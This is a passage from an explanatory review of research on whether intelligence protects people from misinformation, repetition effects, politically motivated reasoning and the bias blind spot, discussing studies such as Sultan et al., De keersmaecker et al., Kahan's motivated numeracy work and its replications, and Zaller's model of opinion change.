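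Other results partly fit crowding out. When Britain switched to digital television, test scores at age 11 rose, mostly among disadvantaged pupils and low achievers. Nieto Castro (2025), as described by Caria and colleagues, attributes this to television keeping children away from company in which they might have drunk alcohol. But in Italy, children of graduates lost about as much as other children, while the Norwegian pattern suggests they should have lost more.

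The Italian school losses are also about ten times larger per year than the Norwegian ones. This may be because a school test taken soon after the change measures what a child has recently learned, much of which the child can make up later. A test at 18 is better evidence of lasting ability, so a fall in school marks does not prove that a child has become less able to reason.

### Short videos and attention

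Most of the television in these studies came in programmes of half an hour or more. Apps such as TikTok show clips that often last less than a minute and that users can skip with a swipe. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) pooled 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. Heavier use was associated with poorer performance or more reported difficulty on measures of thinking, with an average correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response.

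These correlations are about three times as strong as the one between heavy television viewing and people's picture of the world. They do not establish cause either, since people who find it hard to concentrate may prefer short clips to long films. Some studies also measured use with questions about addiction, such as whether people have trouble stopping. Those questions partly measure self-control, so a link with poor self-control should be expected even if the videos have no effect.

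In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still make calls, send texts and go online on a computer. Half, chosen at random, began at once, and the others waited two weeks and served as the comparison group.

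The block improved performance on a computer task requiring steady concentration by about as much as average performance declines over ten years of ageing. Participants also reported better mental health. They spent more time exercising, being outdoors and meeting people in person, which partly accounted for the benefits. As in the television findings, what people did with the time mattered as well as what they gave up.

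Participants knew whether their phones were blocked, so those who expected to benefit may have tried harder on the task. Many did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, so the measured effect was probably smaller than that of a complete break. The block removed news, email, maps and social media along with short videos, so the improvement can't be credited to giving up any one of them. If constant access had been weakening people's concentration, two weeks were enough to undo at least part of the damage. The task measured how well people stayed focused, and someone can improve at that without getting better at judging an argument.

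## Are intelligent people less likely to believe false claims?

People who do well on tests of analytical thinking are better than others at telling true headlines from false ones. Education makes little or no difference once researchers take analytical thinking into account. However, repetition seems to increase belief in false claims about as much among intelligent people as among everyone else, although the experiments are too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

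### Telling true headlines from false ones

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw answers from 31 American studies in which people judged whether headlines were true. The 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements and were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the researchers' model, each headline gives the reader an impression of how true it is. True headlines give a stronger impression on average, and the reader answers "true" when the impression passes a personal threshold. The researchers measured discernment as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions from true and false headlines, and response bias by where the reader sets the threshold. The average participant's discernment was 1.19.

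The model then estimates how discernment varies with each trait. The estimate, β, compares someone one standard deviation below the average on that trait with someone one above it. If scores follow a bell curve, the lower person would outscore about 16% of people and the higher person about 84%. For analytical thinking, measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test, β was 0.66 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81). For education, it was 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13).

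Converted into percentages, these estimates give the following results for a typical headline and a reader who is average in other respects:

| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low analytical thinking | 69% | 36% | 33 points |
| High analytical thinking | 74% | 19% | 55 points |
| Less education | 69% | 26% | 43 points |
| More education | 74% | 28% | 46 points |

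More analytical readers believed about half as many false headlines as less analytical readers. They were somewhat more inclined to call any headline false, but this can't explain the result, because they also believed slightly more of the true headlines. More educated people were slightly more inclined to believe both true and false headlines.

Schooling may still be useful despite the result for education, because the model compares people with different amounts of education but the same score for analytical thinking. If university teaches students to question their first answer, that benefit appears in the model as an effect of analytical thinking, not education. The studies also recorded education in different ways, so the researchers had to reduce it to three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate), which hides any difference between, say, a degree in statistics and one in music.

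### Is analytical thinking the same as intelligence?

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures both ability and habit. In one version, people must say what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the runner is now second. Almost any adult could work this out, but many don't stop to check. People who score well on the test also tend to do well on vocabulary tests, though the link is moderate. Sultan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about analytical thinking but weaker evidence about intelligence in general.

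Some of the link between analytical thinking and discernment may come from how carefully people took part. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs, had much better discernment than those recruited through Lucid, a survey marketplace. The difference of 0.60 was almost as large as the one between high and low analytical thinkers. Sultan and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that some participants click through quickly. Someone in a hurry will probably get the trick questions wrong and misjudge the headlines, whatever their ability.

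In one experiment, people judged headlines slightly more accurately when they had more time to think. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, randomly assigned 760 Americans to judge headlines with either six seconds for each or no time limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it, and response bias, the overall tendency to answer "true" or "false", was about the same. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study typically took only about seven seconds without one. The experiment didn't test how well readers do with ten minutes and a search engine.

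These participants were all American, and those in the pooled studies were all Democrats or Republicans because the analysis left out independents. A study of people mostly from India or the Philippines found a similar result. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 content moderators, who review problematic posts for technology companies. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were better at telling true COVID-19 headlines from false ones. This is weaker evidence than the American result because the researchers had not planned the comparison and measured thinking style after the headline task.

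### The pull of congenial headlines

Participants in the American studies more often believed headlines that suited their own party. They were more willing to call these headlines true (response bias), but not detectably better or worse at telling true ones from false ones (discernment).

The pull was stronger for more analytical people. In Sultan and colleagues' model, it was 0.21 for a low analytical thinker, 0.29 for the average person, and 0.37 for a high analytical thinker. The table shows roughly how this affects belief in false headlines, leaving out estimates that could not be distinguished from zero.

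| Reader | False and uncongenial | False and congenial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low analytical thinking | 32% believed | 40% believed | 8 points |
| High analytical thinking | 14% believed | 24% believed | 10 points |

Analytical readers were slightly more one-sided but much harder to fool. Even when false headlines favored their own side, they believed fewer of them than less analytical readers believed of false headlines that went against their side.

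Sultan and colleagues call the stronger pull "robust, albeit small" and recommend caution about it. Earlier studies disagreed on whether it exists. Small studies could easily miss a small effect, but its size does not explain why some large and representative studies also failed to find it. Familiarity might account for part of the pull, because people see more news from their own side and tend to believe what they have seen before. Classifying the headlines also adds some error. About half of the studies had not recorded which party each headline favoured, so the researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to classify all the headlines. Its classifications matched people's 88% of the time when checked against headlines that people had already classified.

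Even if the stronger pull is real, these studies cannot show that clever people use their skill to defend their party. Experiments on motivated numeracy, in which people interpret numbers that help or hurt their own side, test that idea more directly.

### Repetition affects intelligent people too

People who are good at judging claims can still be swayed by repetition. Suppose Priya rates the truth of a false claim as 2.0 out of 6 when it is new and 2.4 when she has seen it before, while Tom rates it 3.0 and then 3.4. Priya's judgement is better than Tom's both times, but repetition raises her belief as much as his.

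Psychologists had reasons to expect that cognitive ability could either strengthen or weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Intelligent people might be more susceptible because they take in more of a statement the first time and remember it better, while analytical people might be less susceptible because they question the feeling that a familiar statement is true.

De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, tested these predictions in seven studies with 2,196 people. Repetition made statements seem truer in every study. The 606 participants in three of the studies also took an ability test. In one study, students had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 problems as they could, including problems on logic, numbers and shapes. In the other two, participants took a vocabulary test in which they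 matched 50 words to pictures.

Ability had no detectable relationship with how strongly repetition affected a person's answers. The data were about 21 times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was one of a size the researchers considered plausible. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which predict discernment well, also did not predict susceptibility to repetition among 1,258 people, although the evidence for no relationship was weaker (about 8 to 1). People who described themselves as rational thinkers were more susceptible in one study, less susceptible in another and no different in two others.

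The studies could also find no relationship if better memory makes intelligent people more susceptible and better checking makes them less so by about the same amount. The studies measured only the total effect, so they could not separate the two.

Professional experience does not remove the effect of repetition either. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, the content moderators first rated how interesting some headlines were. They later judged 48.5% of these headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. In surveys of ordinary people in India and the Philippines, repetition raised belief in false headlines by similar amounts.

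In the Philippine survey of 1,184 people, repetition affected the more analytical participants slightly less, so thinking style may matter. But this was one of several comparisons that Lin and colleagues had not planned in advance, and its uncertainty interval barely included zero.

### Could the experiments have missed a difference?

When each person judges only a few repeated and a few new statements, their score for susceptibility to repetition depends heavily on luck. If the repeated statements happen to include two that a participant finds plausible for other reasons, she will look more susceptible than she is.

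Reliability measures how much luck affects such scores. It is the correlation between two sets of scores that researchers would get if the same people could take the same test twice under identical conditions, so a reliability of 1 means that luck has no influence. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) reanalysed 32 studies of repetition and found a median expected reliability of .62. Zajdler and Schnuerch argue that many studies have therefore been too imprecise to find links between susceptibility and other traits.

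Low reliability makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose intelligent people really are less susceptible to repetition, with a true correlation of −.30, and the ability test has a reliability of .80. Researchers would then expect to observe

−.30 × √(.62 × .80) = −.30 × .70 = −.21.

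Testing more people doesn't solve this problem. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but it is a precise estimate of −.21 and not of −.30. Each person needs to judge more statements, or the experiment needs to bring out larger differences between people. Zajdler and Schnuerch express this as

reliability = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2/L),

where L is the number of repeated statements each person judges (with an equal number of new ones). The signal-to-noise ratio, γ, is the size of the real differences between people divided by the random variation in one person's answers. Its median across the studies was 0.41.

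The three studies of ability by De keersmaecker and colleagues used only 10 repeated and 10 new statements. With a typical γ, that gives a reliability of about .46, and reaching .80 would take 48 statements of each kind. These figures are rough because the formula is for rating scales, and the studies asked participants to answer "true" or "false".

With a reliability of .46, a true correlation of −.30 would appear as about −.18. The researchers should have noticed a correlation of that size in their combined sample of 606 people, where chance alone would rarely produce one stronger than about .08 in either direction. But they could easily have missed a true correlation of −.10, which would appear as about −.06. Intelligence may therefore give a little protection against repetition, but it is unlikely to give much.

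Susceptibility to the truth effect may vary from day to day with mood or attention, rather than being a lasting trait. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, point out that a search for related traits is bound to fail if the effect is not stable. They measured the same people twice, a week apart, and found little or no correlation between the two scores. Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that this was because each person judged only 20 repeated and 20 new statements each time.

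More recent evidence suggests that the differences last. A preprint, *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (2026), followed 113 people in Belgium and 430 in Britain through five sessions over 33 days. Some people were consistently more susceptible to repetition than others. Many showed a small effect or almost none, and relatively few a large one. Susceptibility was related to a preference for fluency, roughly a liking for things that are easy to take in.

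The preprint found nobody for whom repetition meaningfully reduced belief. *The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) had reported a minority who reliably trusted repeated statements less than new ones. The two results conflict on whether the effect ever reverses, but both suggest that some people resist repetition. If the same people resist it month after month, researchers can measure their resistance over several sessions and properly test whether it correlates with intelligence.

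### Giving up a false belief after a correction

Ability may also matter when someone learns that a claim they accepted is false. De keersmaecker and Roets (2017) studied this in an experiment with 390 people recruited online, which Fradera (2017) describes in *Fake news leaves a lasting impression on the less smart*. Participants read about a nurse called Nathalie. Some also read that she had stolen drugs from her hospital and sold them to buy designer clothes, and they disliked her. Everyone then took a ten-word vocabulary test. Next, the researchers told those who had read about the theft that it had never happened, and showed them the description again with the accusation crossed out.

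Participants' ratings of Nathalie recovered by 50 points on average. But people who scored at least one standard deviation below average on vocabulary still rated her about 10 points lower than did high scorers and people who had never read the accusation. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for authoritarian attitudes and discomfort with uncertainty.

The correction also worked for the low scorers, who dropped most of their bad opinion. The ratings measured an attitude rather than a factual belief, and someone could accept that Nathalie was innocent and still feel uneasy about her. A ten-word test is a crude measure of ability, and Fradera notes that ability might matter directly or only because it goes along with other traits. The experiment gave people an unusually clear correction, with no reason to doubt it. A real newspaper may print its correction a week later on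 an inside page, where readers miss it whatever their ability.

### When skilled readers have more to lose

Exposure to a false story can change skilled readers' answers more than other people's. In *Not who you think?*, Anspach and Carlson (2022) showed 1,079 Americans an imitation Facebook feed in September 2020, before the presidential election. Everyone saw two true posts about Russian interference and two about entertainment. For the last two posts, participants were randomly assigned to see either true reports about postal voting or false reports that bankers from the European Union had bribed election officials to change the vote count. Participants opened whichever articles they liked, then answered two questions about who posed the greatest threat to the election and how foreign adversaries were trying to disrupt it.

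Among people who saw only true posts, those with high information literacy (skill at finding, judging and using information) gave fewer wrong answers, but this advantage disappeared among people who also saw the false posts. The false posts therefore increased wrong answers most among the most skilled readers. Education made no detectable difference in either group.

Anspach and Carlson explain this by saying that people with low information literacy were already misinformed, so the false posts could do them little further harm. But the researchers had made up the bribery story, so hardly anyone could have believed it beforehand. As they acknowledge, people who gave wrong answers without seeing the story may have been guessing. Guessing wrongly would still leave them less room to get worse, even if they held no firm false belief.

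The true posts about Russia suggest another explanation. Both feeds contained the information needed to answer the questions. Skilled readers may have been better at picking it up when nothing contradicted it, and the false posts may have confused them. Under either explanation, their skill gave them an advantage only when the feed was accurate.

Only 28% of people who had the false story in their feed opened either of the two false articles. The rest saw at most a headline, a picture and a short summary. Those who opened an article were much more likely to name the European Union as the main threat (24% compared with 4%), but they had chosen to read it and may already have found the idea appealing.

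### Skill at judging is not immunity to exposure

In headline experiments, researchers ask people directly whether each claim is true, and analytical people do well. People scrolling through a feed are usually looking for something interesting or entertaining, and nobody asks them to check anything, so even those with the skill to spot a false claim may not use it.

Lin and colleagues' later experiments show that the effect of repetition depends on what people are asked when they first see a headline. They repeated their study with 239 content moderators and with the general samples in India and the Philippines. This time, they randomly assigned some participants to judge whether the headlines were accurate when they first saw them, while the others again rated how interesting they were. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the people who had rated interest, but not to those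 who had judged accuracy. In the Philippine sample, those who had judged accuracy even believed the repeated false headlines slightly less than the new ones. Even the content moderators, who judged doubtful posts for a living, needed to be asked about accuracy to avoid the effect.

Ye and colleagues found in their review that this protection may fade within about two days. Lin and colleagues did not test whether it fades, because their participants judged the headlines again in the same sitting.

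In De keersmaecker and colleagues' studies, repetition affected analytical people no less than others, which suggests that even analytical people don't ask themselves whether a claim is true as they read unless something reminds them to. Most of those studies used obscure trivia, such as which opera Verdi wrote last, and an analytical reader has little reason to question such statements. Few readers could have worked out the answer anyway, because checking it takes knowledge of opera more than reasoning skill. An intelligent person will probably start out believing fewer false claims than other people do, but an hour of reading such claims without questioning them is likely to raise her belief by a similar amount.

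## Do intelligent people reason more one-sidedly about politics?

Most people read political evidence in a way that favours their own side, and people who are good with numbers do so about as much as everyone else. In one well-known experiment they were more biased, but most attempts to repeat it have not clearly confirmed that result. People who follow politics closely may still end up with more one-sided beliefs, because they hear more claims and know which ones come from the other side.

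### Why ability might make bias worse

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (working paper 2013, journal article 2017), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argued that the two political sides disagree more about facts as people get better at reasoning. This contradicts the common explanation that they disagree because many people don't understand the evidence. If that were right, better reasoners should agree more.

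Kahan and his colleagues start their argument with what a person gains or loses by holding a belief. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the crime rate or on her own safety. But if everyone she knows holds the same view, she could lose their trust by disagreeing. She therefore has good reason to believe what her group believes, whatever the evidence. They call forming beliefs this way identity-protective cognition.

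Intelligent people have the same reason as others to defend their group's view, but they are better at finding support for it in a difficult set of figures, so they should be the most divided. This argument applies only to facts that have come to signal loyalty to a group. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such questions intelligence should make people more accurate.

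### Skin cream and gun control

The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each person then had to interpret the results of one invented study. Some people saw this table about a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
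| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. They did not see the last column, which gives the answer.

Most people take one of two shortcuts, and both suggest that the cream works. Some notice that 223 is much larger than 75, so most people who used the cream got better. But rashes often clear up on their own, so this means little without knowing what happened to people who did not use the cream. Others notice that 223 is larger than 107, so more people got better with the cream than without it. But more than twice as many people used the cream as did not. A fair comparison has to use the share of each group that got better, and that share was lower with the cream.

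Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the results showed the cream was effective. The rest saw the numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The headings were "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime", again in either order.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing, as expected when both shortcuts lead to the same mistake. In the skin cream versions, liberals and conservatives did equally well, and more numerate people did better. Even in the top tenth on numeracy, only 75% were right.

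In the gun control versions, party affected how people answered. When the 223 cities with a ban appear under "decrease in crime", the shortcut answer is that the ban works. A liberal Democrat likes that answer and is likely to stop there. A conservative Republican dislikes it and, if he is numerate, may look again and discover that crime was more likely to fall in cities without a ban. When the headings are swapped, the conservative tends to stop early and the liberal looks again.

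Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven right. When the correct answer suited their side, the more numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely to find it than the less numerate ones, and the more numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely. When the correct answer went against their side, the advantage was 11 points for liberals and 3 points for conservatives, and both of these differences could be due to chance.

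Numerate people were 45 points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the evidence that bias grows with ability. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 36 points, so the original experiment was compatible with anything from a slight increase in bias to a very large one.

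### Repeating the experiment

Some early follow-ups reported the same result, including one by Kahan and Peters with a new American sample of 1,596 people and one by an Australian team using figures on climate change. Khanna and Sood also appeared to replicate it, but their sample contained nobody with low numeracy, so it could not show whether bias grows with numeracy.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not confirm that numerate people were more biased, although the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Because it was preregistered, the researchers published their plan of analysis before they collected data, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

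Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, most of them British. Instead of gun control, they used invented results about whether a stricter policy for admitting immigrants reduced or increased radicalisation. Participants again tended to misread results that went against their views, but the bias did not grow with numeracy.

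This study could easily have missed some increase in bias among more numerate people. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford them. They calculated that the study could reliably detect only an effect nearly twice as large as the bias itself. The average participant also got 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions right, so the test did little to separate good reasoners from very good ones. Everyone had spent about ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, which might have changed how they approached the table.

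*The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) tested whether people misread unwelcome figures because they have nothing to gain from accuracy. In May 2021, the researchers showed 3,050 Americans invented figures on whether cities that required masks had more or fewer COVID-19 cases, and offered about two thirds of them a dollar for the right answer. Overall accuracy was about 42% with or without the offer.

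Their model gives these chances of a correct answer for people with fairly strong political views:

| | Figures against their side | Figures for their side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The bias was about 12 points larger among numerate people in the unpaid group and 10 points larger in the paid group. Both gaps are in the same direction as Kahan's and about half the size. If numeracy made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 7% of the time in the unpaid group and 2% in the paid group. The unpaid comparison, which most closely matched the original experiment, counts as a failure to replicate under the usual 5% cut-off, but the results are more accurately described as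 weak support for the original finding than as evidence against it.

The result is harder to interpret because participants were biased overall only if they took the numeracy test after seeing the table. Among those who took the test first, whether the figures fit their politics had no effect on accuracy. Perhaps answering a few arithmetic questions first led people to treat the table as another one, but Chung and colleagues did not test this.

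The best single test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan had argued that some replications failed because they used small groups of volunteers who were not typical Americans. Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of US adults, after one of the original researchers agreed the panel was suitable. They kept the original numbers and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

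Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (0.111 against 0.110 on the model's scale). On gun control, the original topic, people with below-average numeracy showed a bias of about 19 points, compared with 2 points for those above average. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that could also be due to chance.

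Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. They count Persson's study as mixed, though other researchers call it a failure. The count is crude because it gives a failure with 55 participants the same weight as Chung's, which had 3,050. But together with the large representative sample, it makes it unlikely that bias increases strongly with numeracy.

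The bias toward welcome readings has replicated much better. It appeared in the original experiment, in the European one and across Stagnaro's five topics, but it does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic, and found no sign that Democrats and Republicans read the figures differently.

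### Myside bias and intelligence

Psychologists have found much the same thing without using tables of numbers. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the invented town's new water plant grade the same argument for building it, and the supporter gives it a B and the opponent a D. At least one of them is probably grading the conclusion as well as the argument.

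In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed several kinds of experiments and concluded that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. This is surprising, because intelligent people do better on most tests of reasoning. It contradicts both the view that intelligence cures the bias and the view that it makes the bias much worse.

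An intelligent person can therefore be more accurate than others and just as one-sided. In Stagnaro's data, numerate people read both welcome and unwelcome tables more accurately than others did, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of table was about the same. The pooled headline studies found that analytical readers favored congenial headlines slightly more than other readers did, so one-sidedness may increase slightly with ability in some tasks. People generally believe they are less biased than others, so an able person has little reason to suspect that her skill doesn't protect her from bias.

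### Motives or prior beliefs?

Even the surviving bias may not come from loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object that experiments like Kahan's don't separate political loyalty from prior belief. Liberals and conservatives differ in both their loyalties and their beliefs about whether gun control works, and either difference could affect how they read the table. If numerate people did show more bias, they might be relying more on what they already believed, without trying to protect their standing in a group.

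Relying on prior beliefs can be sensible. If a table seemed to show that smoking lengthens life, readers of every party would suspect a mistake and check the figures again. They would check less carefully if the table seemed to show that smoking kills. This might look like one-sided reasoning, even though the readers only wanted to get the answer right.

These experiments asked what a table showed, not whether gun control works. A reader's earlier opinion should therefore not affect her answer, but it can affect which answers she checks. Kahan and colleagues' data provide slight evidence of this. People with average political views were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime than when it was that the ban reduced crime. The researchers suggest that many people on both sides already expected such bans to fail.

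Stagnaro and his colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking people about their prior beliefs on each topic as well as their politics. People were about 6 points more likely to find the correct answer when it matched their prior belief. After the researchers adjusted for prior belief, people were still about 8 points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their political side. Both therefore seem to matter, though some of those 8 points may still come from prior beliefs, because survey questions measure them imperfectly.

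The effects of political loyalty and prior belief are also hard to separate in principle. A conservative may doubt gun control because he wants to agree with his friends, or because he has read the research and found it unconvincing. If his belief came from loyalty, adjusting for the belief removes part of loyalty's effect. If it came from the research, not adjusting for the belief means attributing the effect of evidence to loyalty.

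Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) take the objection further in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. Even if his explanation is right, they conclude, numerate people as he describes them have plenty of motivation to reason but do not engage in motivated reasoning.

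Suppose a diner adds up her restaurant bill only when the total looks too high. She does each sum honestly, and every error she finds is real. Yet over the years she pays less than she owes, because she never discovers the bills that were too low. Her wish to save money determines when she does the sum but doesn't affect the result. Similarly, a numerate conservative who looks again at an unwelcome table weighs the evidence properly, while a numerate liberal who stops at the shortcut makes the same mistake that most people make about skin cream.

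Psychologists disagree about what motivated reasoning is, and a broader definition would include deciding when to stop thinking. But the difference between twisting evidence and stopping too soon matters for what might help. If intelligent people twist evidence, teaching them to reason better could make them better at twisting it, whereas a prompt to check the other interpretation might be enough if they only stop too soon.

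*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reports that when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the figures before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the study had only 55 participants.

The claim that false political beliefs don't harm the people who hold them also fails in some cases. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point to people who refused COVID-19 vaccines because doubting them had become a sign of loyalty. A mistake about a vaccine can kill the person who makes it, unlike a mistake about gun control, which does her little harm.

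### Hearing more and accepting less

In all these experiments, everyone receives the same evidence. Outside the laboratory, people who follow politics hear far more of it than people who don't. The political scientist John Zaller built a model of opinion change around this difference in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message has to reach a person before she can accept or reject it, so

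influence = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received.

People who pay close attention to politics receive more political messages. But they also know more about which side a message comes from and how their own side would answer it, so they accept fewer messages from their opponents. Someone who pays little attention may accept an opponent's claim because she doesn't notice that it conflicts with her other views.

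Suppose Carla, Dev and Ruth all mildly support their town's mayor. Carla ignores local politics, Dev reads about it now and then, and Ruth attends every council meeting. The mayor's opponents claim the new water plant wasted public money, while her supporters claim it saved money.

| | Chance of hearing each claim | Accepts opponents' claim if heard | Influence of opponents' claim | Accepts supporters' claim if heard | Influence of supporters' claim |
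|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10% | 80% | 8% | 90% | 9% |
| Dev | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Ruth | 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% | 81% |

The opponents are most likely to win over Dev. Carla would probably believe them if she heard them, but she rarely does. Ruth nearly always hears them and seldom believes them.

Moderately attentive people are most open to persuasion only when many inattentive people miss the message and attentive people firmly resist it. If the opponents put a leaflet through every door, all three voters would hear the claim, and its influence would be 80% on Carla, 50% on Dev and 10% on Ruth. If Ruth instead had her original chance of hearing the claim but accepted 60% of opponents' claims rather than 10%, its influence on her would be 54%, the highest of the three.

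Ruth hears nearly all the claims from her own side and has no reason to resist them, so they influence her nine times as much as the opponents' claims do. For Carla, the two influences are almost equal. Ruth becomes the most one-sided of the three even though she hears both sides equally often and never misreads a figure. Her resistance to the opponents' claims may be reasonable, if she knows good answers to them, or it may be prejudice, but the model gives the same result in both cases.

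Differences in what people have already heard about politics could explain why surveys and experiments seem to disagree. Kahan and colleagues cite surveys in which Americans with more education, numeracy or scientific knowledge were more divided by party over climate change. If these people also follow politics more closely, they will have heard more of their own side's arguments and learned how to dismiss the other side's. Experiments that give everyone the same table of data remove that difference, and in most of them more numerate people were not clearly more biased.

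Zaller's model, however, is about attention, which is only loosely related to intelligence. A brilliant mathematician who never reads the news is in Carla's position. Resistance can also change. When researchers paid committed Fox viewers to watch CNN, the viewers accepted some of what they heard. Those claims had not influenced them before partly because they had hardly ever watched CNN.

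## Does knowing that a source is unreliable protect the reader?

Knowing that a source is unreliable protects readers if they know it while they read and still remember it when they use the information. A general warning that some claims may be false makes little measurable difference. The protection tends to fade, because people can remember a claim after they have forgotten where it came from. Many readers take no precautions, because they think poor sources mislead only other people.

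### How well people judge their own resistance

Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, proposed that people who see a persuasive message expect it to influence others more than themselves. One of his examples, reproduced in the blog post *The Third Person Effect*, comes from two American surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude toward Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

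These answers are hard to reconcile. Either respondents exaggerated the effect on others or failed to notice the effect on themselves, and Davison raised the second possibility. Surveys like these can't show which happened, because they record only what people think influences them. For this reason, researchers now also call the third-person effect "third-person perception", according to *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*.

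People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave 653 Americans and Canadians short descriptions of biases. Participants rated how much they and the average respondent showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The mean rating was 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for the average respondent. For confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, the ratings were 4.16 and 4.80. When asked, 58% said they expected an objective measure to match their ratings of themselves.

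Intelligence does not seem to reduce the blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that it was slightly larger among people with more cognitive ability, although they relied on self-reported test scores. Mandel and colleagues gave participants a reasoning test and found the same link in two experiments, with a correlation of .20 each time. Differences in ability are therefore associated with only about 4% of the variation in the blind spot.

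"Why smart people are stupid", a *New Yorker* article about the 2012 study, claimed that intelligent people are more prone to bias. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues wrote that intelligent people are less prone to most biases. Their new finding was that cognitive ability doesn't help people see their own biases.

Intelligent people are partly right to think they are less biased than others. In the second experiment, Mandel and colleagues also tested 404 people for six biases. The more intelligent participants showed less of three of these, including belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. But intelligence made no detectable difference to self-serving bias or to the halo effect, which is letting one good quality in a person improve one's judgement of everything else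 about them. Myside bias, which matters most for slanted news, also has little to do with intelligence. A clever reader of a slanted newspaper may therefore have good reason to trust her logic, but her intelligence gives her little reason to think she is impartial.

Part of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask the question. Participants first read that people in general show a bias, and then rate how much the average respondent shows it. A participant who believes the description will give a high rating, but she has learned nothing about herself in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while 50% rated themselves above it. People may be less overconfident than these ratings suggest.

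The link with ability also differed between the two experiments. In the first, more able people gave themselves lower bias ratings but rated others about the same as everyone else did. In the second, they rated themselves about the same as everyone else did but rated others as more biased. These results are weak evidence that ability makes overconfidence worse, and no evidence that it makes people more modest.

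### Warnings and truth judgements

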